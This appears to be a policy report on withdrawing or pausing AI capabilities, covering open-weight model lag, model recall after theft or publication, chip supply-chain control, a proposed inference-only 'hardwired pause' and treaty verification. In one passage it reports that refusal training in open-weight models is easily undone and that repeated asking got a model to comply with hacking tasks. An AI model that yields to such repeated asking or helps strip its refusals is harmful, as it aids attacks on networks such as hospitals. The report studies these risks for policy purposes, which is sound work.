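| August 2025 | Epoch AI | Models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | All open-weight models, general ability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | All open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

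Epoch AI's estimate of four months may be too low. It puts the average gap since January at eight points and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points is about seven months of progress. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private tests. But it adds that private testers often run Chinese models through outside firms, which may run them badly and make the gap look larger than it is.

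The hacking tests matter most here, because hacking is one of the abilities a government might want to withdraw. AISI used 70 short exercises and a set of simulated company networks. On the short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. The main network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as a model almost seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the lag seemed to be shrinking.

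It is less clear whether the lag will stay that short. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat them. Epoch AI's October figure covers a newer model, GLM-5.3, but comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again. GLM-5.3 did much better in Z.ai's own testing. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Developers have an interest in publicising the tests on which their models do well, so Epoch AI's combined score is the better guide.

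The gaming-card figure is the oldest in the table, and Epoch AI has not published a newer one. Its data include Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, which scored 53 on a general index in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, a model less than eight months older, scored 52. About a week later, GPT-5 scored 69. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

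### One model kept, stolen or published

Suppose a developer releases a model, and six weeks later it turns out to help amateurs break into hospital networks. The weights take up a terabyte, and one server can run the model. The government wants the capability withdrawn.

If the developer has kept the weights to itself, the government can order it to switch the model off, and everyone outside the company, including amateurs, loses access the same day. They keep whatever they already made with the model, such as attack scripts. Nobody can yet prove that a developer has deleted its weights, but the government knows which company to question, and that company has offices, staff and a business to lose.

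Suppose an employee copied the weights onto a hard drive a week before the order. If the developer notices at once and the police find the drive, the recall can still work. After that, its success depends on whether the thief has made a second copy, which only the thief can know. Watching the thief after the discovery may not help because, as Barnett points out, a thief can pass on copies before surveillance begins.

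Switching off the hosted service would still help in this case, since one stolen copy on one server can serve only a few attackers. But it would also take the model away from the hospitals' own security staff while the thief kept it. The thief may never share the model, because an intelligence agency gains from being the only outsider with a copy, and a criminal who sells copies creates competitors. So there might be only two holders for years, but the government could not tell whether there were two or fifty and would have to plan for fifty.

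If the developer published the weights on the first day, thousands of people may have them by the time of the order. The government can have the download page taken down and tell hosting firms to stop offering the model, and many law-abiding users would delete their copies. This would reduce casual misuse, perhaps by a lot, but it would do little to stop people who want to attack hospitals. AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In its tests, V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but asking again a few times got it to comply.

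A model can no longer be recalled once a copy reaches someone the authorities cannot identify. Publishing the model makes this happen within minutes, while after a theft it might happen the same evening or never. Barnett rates even the training of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, whether or not anyone releases it. That makes sense if a single hidden copy could cause a catastrophe, but it is too strict for the hospital model. A few hidden copies of that model would be a serious crime problem, but taking the tool away from everyone else would still be worth doing.

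Z.ai's GLM-5.3 went from restricted access to publication within about two months in 2026. In the middle of August, Axios reported that Z.ai was letting only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments. Until it published the model, Z.ai could have withdrawn it by itself. By 16 October Epoch AI was ranking it as the best open-weight model at hacking. Developers of the Firefox browser publish security fixes in the source code before the update reaches users. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had worked backwards from such fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

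### Why smallpox was easier to collect

The smallpox stocks that WHO collected were also small and easy to multiply, since a single vial could be used to grow more. About 75 laboratories had held the virus, probably more than the number of developers that have strong AI models today, yet WHO reduced the number of laboratories to two.

Copying a file of model weights takes a few hours and puts nobody at risk, whereas growing smallpox virus took a laboratory and trained staff, and a mistake could kill. WHO could list the laboratories and write to them because they worked openly, with directors and government funding, but people who download a model need not give their names. Most of the laboratories also had little use for the virus once smallpox was extinct. Someone who holds a strong model can use it every day, and so has a good reason to refuse a request to give it up.

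The forgotten smallpox vials found in 2014 are closer to the AI case, since backup disks of model weights are at least as easy to forget. But whoever found a vial would still have needed a laboratory to use it, while someone who found the weights would need a server with enough memory, which many companies and universities already have.

### The adaptation buffer

AI capabilities take time to spread beyond their first holder. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer", a limited window in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Hospitals could fix their networks, for instance, and governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment.

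Her argument depends on the distinction between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability. The best models of the day keep getting more expensive to train, so their makers stay few and visible. A fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper to reproduce each year as algorithms improve, so its makers become more numerous and harder to track. For example, if Epoch AI's estimates are roughly right, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on the ECI than Grok 4 had six months earlier, with about one eighty-fifth of the training compute.

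Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that trying to indefinitely prevent a given AI capability from spreading would be intrusive and ineffective.

She supports two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay publishing the weights of models with new dangerous abilities, as Z.ai briefly did, and researchers can improve their forecasts of those abilities so that preparation starts earlier. She says that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, and that her argument does not cover the danger of AI systems escaping human control.

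Measurements since then suggest that the buffer is short. Toner wrote that it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a gaming laptop. Epoch AI puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for gaming cards, and the lag is about half a year for a hacking ability that runs on a server. By comparison, the first warning about CFCs came 13 years before the treaty.

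Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who think AI will spread much as earlier technologies did, cite the short gap as a reason not to rely on restrictions. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but think this would gain a few months at most, so governments' urgent priority should be resilience. They warn that a regime built on restricting access could fail all at once if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues take a similar view in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They expect control over who has a capability to become less feasible as developers multiply, and propose adaptation to complement it.

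Withdrawal can still work during the buffer, because the capability has only a few known holders. Withdrawing one hosted model does not by itself extend the buffer, since open-weight developers keep training. It does stop them from distilling that model's answers, which may slow them a little. Extending the buffer by much would require slowing the developers who are catching up.

Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. That is right for running a finished model, which takes one server, but much less so for training a new frontier model. Toner draws the same distinction for limits on chip exports. She writes that they are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

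## Concentrated producers: what control of the chip supply chain could achieve

Nobody can recall a model file once others have copied it, but governments can locate the factories that would supply the next large training cluster. AI resembles CFCs and leaded petrol in this respect, since a small group of firms made those products for millions of users. But AI chips keep working for years, so control over the factories would determine who can get more chips and at first do little about those already running.

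### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia and AMD design and sell AI chips, while Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. All four send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, instead of manufacturing the chips themselves.

The foundry builds circuits on a disc of silicon one layer at a time by projecting patterns of light onto it, a step called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Glass lenses absorb this light, so the machines direct it with very precise mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and only the German company Zeiss makes their mirrors. Berkeley professors Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday write in Mint that the machines ship in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the price of a machine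 at about $400 million.

TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that deliver the model's weights to the logic quickly enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. The last big step is advanced packaging, in which TSMC mounts logic and memory close together on one base. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or yield (the share of chips that work).

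| Stage | Suppliers | Home | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | All |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss | Germany | All |
| Advanced logic | TSMC | Taiwan | Almost all |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC | Taiwan | Dominant |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | All, between the three |
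| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and others | Mostly United States | Divided among several firms |

### The argument for control

The argument that control of this chain could do for AI what control of a few producers did for CFCs has four premises:

1. Frontier AI needs chips that only a handful of firms can supply.
2. A few governments can control those firms.
3. No other supply will appear in time.
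4. Without new chips, the capability declines.

### Does frontier AI need these chips?

Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, probably for four to six months. The same calculation on 1,000 chips would take 33 to 50 years, so a developer without a very large number of advanced chips can't realistically train a model like that today.

But small AI models can also run on gaming cards, and there are far more of these than data-centre chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, and say more research is needed on whether these could be enough to break an agreement. Training on tens of thousands of gaming cards would be very awkward, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and gaming cards have little memory and slow connections to each other.

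A developer might instead split one training run across many small clusters, though nobody has yet trained a frontier model this way. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic that such a run creates, but he concedes that a competent adversary could evade the traffic monitoring.

Frontier AI needs these chips for training. Running a finished model takes only a few of them, and control of ASML or TSMC cannot take away an existing eight-chip server.

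### Can a few governments control the firms?

Governments already restrict exports from this supply chain. Since 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and the Netherlands does not let ASML ship its EUV machines there. American rules also apply to many foreign products that rely on American technology.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a full control regime in which inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would refuse transfers to anyone outside the regime, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough today, because in the worst case governments could halt production altogether at a handful of sites.

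Smuggling is the obvious way round such a regime, but it can only increase the number of chips a country has, not give it a chip industry. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists smuggled American chips among the ways Chinese developers keep up, and Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to follow. Chips cost around $40,000 each and fit in a suitcase. EUV machines are harder to smuggle, because transactions of $400 million are much easier to trace, as *AI breakout time* notes. A stolen machine would also be hard to run without spare parts and servicing from ASML.

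*AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, recommends stricter rules for manufacturing equipment than for chips on similar grounds. AI chips typically last only a few years, but a factory can keep making them for many years. A country could also join the treaty, build up its own supply chain and then leave.

It is less certain that governments would keep up the controls. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that he seemed to have won nothing from China in return, and that the sales risked alienating important allies. The H200 came out in 2024 and Nvidia has since released more powerful chips, but companies still use it widely for training. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the policy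 would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That is close to the total of 1.12 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China, so one decision in Washington could undo years of restriction.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether control is technically feasible. They set aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that the H200 decision raises. The British government had complete control over the last plant making lead additive for petrol, but let it export the additive for years.

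China also has some leverage over the chain. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday list refined rare earths among its bottlenecks, and China refines most of the world's rare earths. An attempt to control chips against China's wishes could therefore deprive the Western firms of some of their materials. If China agreed to the controls, its position in rare earths would strengthen them.

### Could China build its own supply in time?

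China is the only country with a serious chance of building a separate supply chain for AI chips. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes China's response to the export controls as a bet on cheap electricity, domestic AI chips and open models that need less compute. Weaker chips use more electricity for the same work, so cheap power partly makes up for their inefficiency.

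The difficulty is in lithography. According to Fithian, China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs to import other components. That type uses deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength than the light in the best machines, so factories have to expose the finest layers several times, and each extra exposure could ruin the chip. In 2024 SMIC, China's largest foundry, was making 7-nanometre AI chips this way, with low yields and about three years behind the leading process, according to *Building the Pause Button* by the campaign group PauseAI. Koopmanschap and Barten count three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, none of them Chinese.

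Buying or copying the machines would not be enough either. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay that calls for taking apart both the chips and the factories, argues that TSMC depends on specialised knowledge that no single employee has, so only the company as a team can make the most advanced chips. This resembles the tacit knowledge of warhead designers. Barnett adds that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. He does not rule out a new method that works without giant factories, but thinks one is unlikely in the near term.

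A rival supply would therefore be late and small, but China might not need a very large one. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that a million H200s would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, so their expected output was below 500,000. If each of the 100,000 chips that trained Astra does the work of three H200s, China would need 300,000 of its own chips to match that cluster, or at least seven months of output. Chinese companies also want those chips for other purposes, and making 300,000 weaker chips work together is difficult. But a supply of that size could probably support one training run on the scale of today's frontier.

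Cutting China off would have more effect on later progress. ChinaTalk notes that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, and that China is short of chips. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If that is right, a chip shortage would hold China back more once American developers stopped supplying ideas to copy.

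A secret supply looks much less likely than an open one. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide today, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. Fithian thinks a determined China or United States could possibly build the whole chain at home, but that other countries could slow it down a lot and that doing it in secret would be very hard. Still, a superpower with a strong motive might make a lot of progress in ten years, and a ban on foreign chips would strengthen China's motive.

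### What happens to the chips already sold?

CFC users needed regular supplies, but a chip owner needs a new chip only when an old one breaks or is no longer worth running. AI capabilities would therefore probably not decline quickly after chip production stopped.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Suppose that no factory makes another one, and that the existing chips last five years on average. If a chip is equally likely to fail in any year of its life, about 18% of the survivors stop working each year. The number left after t years, in millions, is:

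S(t) = 20.2 · e^(−t/5)

After ten years the exponential term is about 0.135, so about 2.7 million chips still work, 27 times the 100,000 that trained GPT-6 Astra. If the average chip lasted three years instead of five, the number still working after ten years would be seven times that 100,000.

| Years after production stops | Average life 3 years | Average life 5 years | Average life 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
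| 0 | 20.2 million | 20.2 million | 20.2 million |
| 5 | 3.8 million | 7.4 million | 10.8 million |
| 10 | 0.7 million | 2.7 million | 5.8 million |
| 20 | 26,000 | 370,000 | 1.7 million |
| Time until 100,000 remain | 16 years | 27 years | 42 years |

This model is crude, and its errors run in both directions. Chips of the same age might wear out at about the same time, in which case the stock would collapse towards the end instead of shrinking smoothly. Many owners retire working chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so if nobody made newer chips, they would probably run the old ones for longer. The model also leaves out the chips that factories would make before the halt began, and algorithmic progress, which lowers the number of chips a given AI model needs.

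The 2.7 million surviving chips would be 27 times the 100,000 that trained Astra, but they would belong to many different owners, and someone would have to bring enough of them together to train a model. China's count would shrink from 1.12 million to about 150,000. That is still more than Astra used, although many of China's chips would be older and slower.

The shortage would have even less effect on running existing models. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, estimate that all of the world's specialised AI video services, which produce about seven billion videos a year, need about 72,600 graphics processors in 2026. That is less than 3% of the 2.7 million chips left after ten years, and video is one of the most demanding uses of AI. Companies serving hundreds of millions of chatbot users would feel the shortage well before then, and prices would rise. But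 a small group that wanted to run one dangerous model could still easily find the eight chips it needed.

CFC producers also left a large stock in fridges and foam, which leaked out over decades. This was tolerable under the treaty because the stock shrank and nobody could turn an old fridge into something more harmful. Old AI chips are different because an owner who has used them to answer customers' questions could connect them to other chips and start training a new model.

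Controlling production alone would therefore slow the growth of AI capabilities within a year or two, but would take decades to roll back existing ones. For a faster decline, governments would also have to deal with the chips already installed, for example by restricting how companies use them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one way to enforce a temporary pause, requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Such a rule could apply to existing chips from the first day and would need no new hardware. But a company could break it just as quickly, since the chips could still train models.

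### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would build the limit into the chips themselves. The statistician Fithian and the philosopher Holliday explained it to Nautilus and summarised it in Mint with the economist Eichengreen. Under the plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. Governments would register the existing training chips and check that nobody was training on them. Owners would phase out those chips as inference-only chips became plentiful. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

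Under the plan's exemptions, training-capable chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for research that users declare and outsiders can inspect.

Inference-only chips are possible because only training changes the weights. Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs. Designers could also make it run only approved models.

The strictest version is a chip with the model built into it. Taalas, a Canadian company, makes a demonstration chip called the HC1 that holds the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, permanently in its circuits. Those weights cannot change, so nobody can train the model further on the chip. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the HC1 also has some ordinary memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behavior. Somebody would have to compute those adapters on other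 hardware.

The HC1 produces nearly 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second for one user, about 48 times as many as Nvidia's B200 chip does with the same model, according to Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck*. Taalas reported the speed, and AI Central had found no independent tests. The model has eight billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would fill about 125 such chips. Running a model across that many chips may be practical in a data centre, but no one has shown it.

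Most chips that companies now sell for inference would not qualify. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Google's and Amazon's own chips, and chips from the start-up Cerebras, as hardware for both training and inference at scale. Regulators would need a definition based on what a chip cannot do, since a chip marketed for inference may also be able to train models.

The HC1 also needs no HBM or advanced packaging, and TSMC makes it with an older 6-nanometre process. The replacement chips would therefore be easier to produce, and the plan might appeal more to China, since SMIC's process is not far behind. But the chips would also skip two of the narrowest stages in the supply chain. A factory could print training-capable chips on the same machines, so inspectors would have to see what each factory was printing. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that governments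 would have to monitor chip factories strictly.

The plan would pause AI models rather than roll them back, since people would keep using the ones they have. It would roll back training capacity, because companies that can train frontier models today would no longer be able to. It would also make the approved models harder to withdraw. Taalas says it can update a model by changing only two layers of the chip, but Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* notes that this works only for chips that are still in the factory. If an approved model turned out to be dangerous three years into the pause, governments would have to collect the chips, though they could at least count them, unlike copies of a file.

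### What the plan needs from the United States and China

Fithian and Holliday assume that both governments want a pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing too, but not that they trust each other. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for some time, which might interest China in joining, but the full ten years would require both countries. ChinaTalk's estimate of how much Chinese developers learn from American ones gives some support to the United States going first, since Chinese progress would probably slow too.

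Fithian thinks the two sides could check on each other mainly because any useful cheating would have to be on a large scale. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the cheater would have to convince the world that all those chips were being used for something else. According to Fithian, all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone.

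Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the security company Gladstone AI, thinks a treaty between the US and China is a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. In the interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (Shapira, October 2026), he also says that the technology to confidently verify a Chinese halt does not exist yet. He expects Trump and Xi to reach an emergency agreement, but only after an AI disaster that kills people. A hardwired pause would suit that situation poorly, because an emergency deal would have to work immediately and replacing the chips would take years. Governments would need rules about the existing chips first and could change the hardware later.

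Amodei's objection is broader, since he considers any pause infeasible and does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research in the United States as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations fail. Amodei and Lifland mostly disagree about how long safety research will take, which cannot be settled by measuring chips.

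Stopping production of training chips would solve one problem with an ordinary pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a deal in which the United States and China stop developing better models but continue to build data centres. Compute grows throughout the pause, so each year a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier more quickly, which weakens the deal even if nobody breaks it. In the paper's calculations, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation going for almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Under a hardwired pause, the number of chips available to a cheat would shrink every year, though the number needed would also shrink as algorithms improved.

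The end of an ordinary pause is also dangerous, because companies could put all their accumulated chips into training at once. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that this "compute overhang" could lead to very fast progress after an agreement ends. A hardwired pause would leave few training chips to accumulate. The factories would still exist, however, so a government could order them to go back to the old designs, though it would have to wait for the chips.

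Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday list several ways their plan could fail. Leaders might not have the patience for a decade of cooperation. The pause might not last without a sufficiently complete count of existing chips, which is where the example of 2.7 million surviving chips matters most. They also think violations could become easier to hide as training gets more efficient. They answer that a country that cheated would give up years of future cooperation for a short-term gain, which is a good argument if leaders believe the gain is modest. A leader who thought the first country to build a much smarter AI would have a permanent advantage might not be persuaded.

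### Would chipmakers gain as DuPont did?

DuPont backed limits on CFCs partly because only regulation would make customers pay for the substitutes. Chipmakers could have a similar reason to back limits on new AI models. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write that model-specific chips are a poor investment now because developers replace their best models so often. Techzine reports that a chip takes many months and often years to design, test and manufacture, and the model inside it may be obsolete by then. One analyst told Network World that buyers would then lose the chip and the model together. A ten-year halt on releasing better models would remove most of this risk.

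Several chipmakers also have products they could sell, or adapt to sell, under such a regime. AMD agreed in 2026 to buy Taalas. Google has been working on a chip, Frozen v2, that builds parts of its Gemini model's design into the hardware. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* reports that Nvidia paid $20 billion in December 2025 for the inference business of Groq, whose chips produce a model's answers quickly. DuPont had much less to sell in 1986, when it had no finished substitute.

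But Nvidia does not have the excess factories and flat prices that DuPont had. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed slowing AI development in September 2026 and told the industry to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia also earns money from customers who replace their chips every few years to keep up with new models. A chip with the best permitted model built into it would not go out of date during the pause, so customers would buy another only when it broke or when they needed more capacity.

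AMD might welcome a rule change that made Nvidia's strongest products unsellable. The three memory companies and TSMC's packaging business would lose sales if chips like the HC1 replaced chips that need HBM, although TSMC would still make the new chips.

The largest gains might go to the companies that own the approved models. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that frontier developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position. American CFC producers expected to profit from the shortage that the Montreal Protocol created, and OpenAI and Anthropic would similarly sell models that no newcomer was allowed to surpass. The heads of both companies have already asked for a slowdown, so if part of the AI industry changes sides as DuPont did, it is more likely to be the developers than Nvidia.

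## Verifiability: what inspectors could check

A ban on new training chips would last only while the United States and China each believed the other was complying. Verifiability is a party's ability to show others who distrust it that it has complied. An honest government needs it as much as a suspicious one. South Africa had given up its nuclear bombs, but it needed old operating records from an enrichment plant to persuade others.

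Governments that tried to withdraw AI capabilities or halt new ones would have to verify four things. From easiest to hardest, these are that a country has declared its large data centres, that the chips inside are not training prohibited models, that restricted research has stopped, and that a model's weights are gone.

### Why CFCs were easier to check

CFCs from any factory mix into the same air and stay there for decades, which is how measurements at a station in Hawaii helped expose production in China that was missing from the treaty's own reports. The scientists didn't need anyone's permission to take these measurements, and they could still detect the gas years after its release.

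Computing leaves no such record. A data centre draws electricity and gives off heat, but these signs are local, resemble those of other industrial sites and stop when the chips stop. After a training run ends, the main evidence of it is the model itself, which its owner may keep on a disk. AI inspectors therefore have to count equipment, enter buildings and talk to people, and most of that requires the inspected country's consent.

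### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Missiles were also easier to check than AI. Political scientists who compared arms control across 24 weapons technologies traced much of the difference to how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is built into armed forces and the economy. The second feature matters because inspecting a widely used technology also reveals much that the agreement doesn't cover.

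In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans wanted inspectors on the ground, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. American intelligence could now distinguish the two from a distance. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

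Civilian and military nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States accepted inspectors anyway, because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Anti-satellite weapons were hard to distinguish from other space technology and hard to inspect without revealing other secrets, and talks on banning them failed. The Soviets wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not prove it was harmless without exposing other space systems that their armed forces and economy relied on.

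AI has the same two problems as satellites. A model that schedules deliveries for a supermarket can schedule them for an army, and inspectors may have to look inside it to tell which it does. Armies and companies are also putting AI into almost everything. The same political scientists conclude that controls on military AI face insurmountable obstacles, and suggest that states make rules about behaviour instead of capabilities.

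That conclusion is less damaging to a cap on the size of training runs, because a cap applies to military and civilian models alike, so inspectors don't have to tell them apart. But they would have to tell training from inference on the same chips, which is a similar problem. Inspections under a cap could also still expose sensitive information, because one data centre may hold medical records, trade secrets and defence work.

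### A draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of a treaty built on such a cap, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it can be done safely. The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each has a veto, and other countries would join later.

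| Limit in the draft | What it means | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | No new training run may exceed it | Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as much, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| 10²³ operations | No further training of an existing model may exceed it | A tenth of the cap on new models |
| 10²² operations | Larger runs need approval and monitoring | About a week's work for 16 H100 chips |
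| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must be in declared sites | About $500,000 worth of chips in 2025 |

Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster above the size limit, bring it into a declared site and hand over a register of the chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. For a run big enough to need approval, the developer would submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing.

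Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will get more out of each operation. Other proposals set much higher caps. Among those that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, PauseAI's would ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations and Aguirre's would ban those above 10²⁷.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is a pause with hardly any rollback. They accept that nobody can stop people using models whose weights are already public, but they think governments could prevent large modifications, which take many more chips than running the models. They say the rules would have to cover inference too, and would be more invasive, if someone had already trained a model that was catastrophic merely to run.

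A much smaller first step would be for the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, as IFP, an American think tank, recommends.

### Are the large data centres declared?

A country can declare a data centre and let foreign inspectors count its chips and leave cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say this could begin immediately, because it requires access but no new technology. It is harder for the country to show that it has declared all its data centres.

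Inspectors could keep track of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret buildings, because only a few factories make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of this remainder could be traced as well, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for.

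Inspectors did the same kind of calculation with South Africa's uranium. A gap of a million chips is only 5% of the total, but it is ten times the roughly 100,000 chips that trained GPT-6 Astra. Most of the missing chips probably belong to many small owners with nothing to hide, so a secret cluster could have at most a million chips and would probably have far fewer.

Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. A government could locate a larger share of its own companies' chips by requiring the companies to report them and by checking sales records.

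A rival state can use satellites to find large data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this works reliably for sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The cooling equipment makes them recognisable. A 10-megawatt site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat, so it has cooling towers or large chillers that would be odd on an ordinary building with the same floor area.

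| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres worldwide at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The last column gives rough 2023 estimates for all kinds of data centre. Electricity records have the same problem as satellites, since a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill.

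The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain, partly because it comes from a single open-source analysis. That analysis, a classifier published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say this does not establish the smallest detectable site, and intelligence agencies may well do better. The figure also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. With deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

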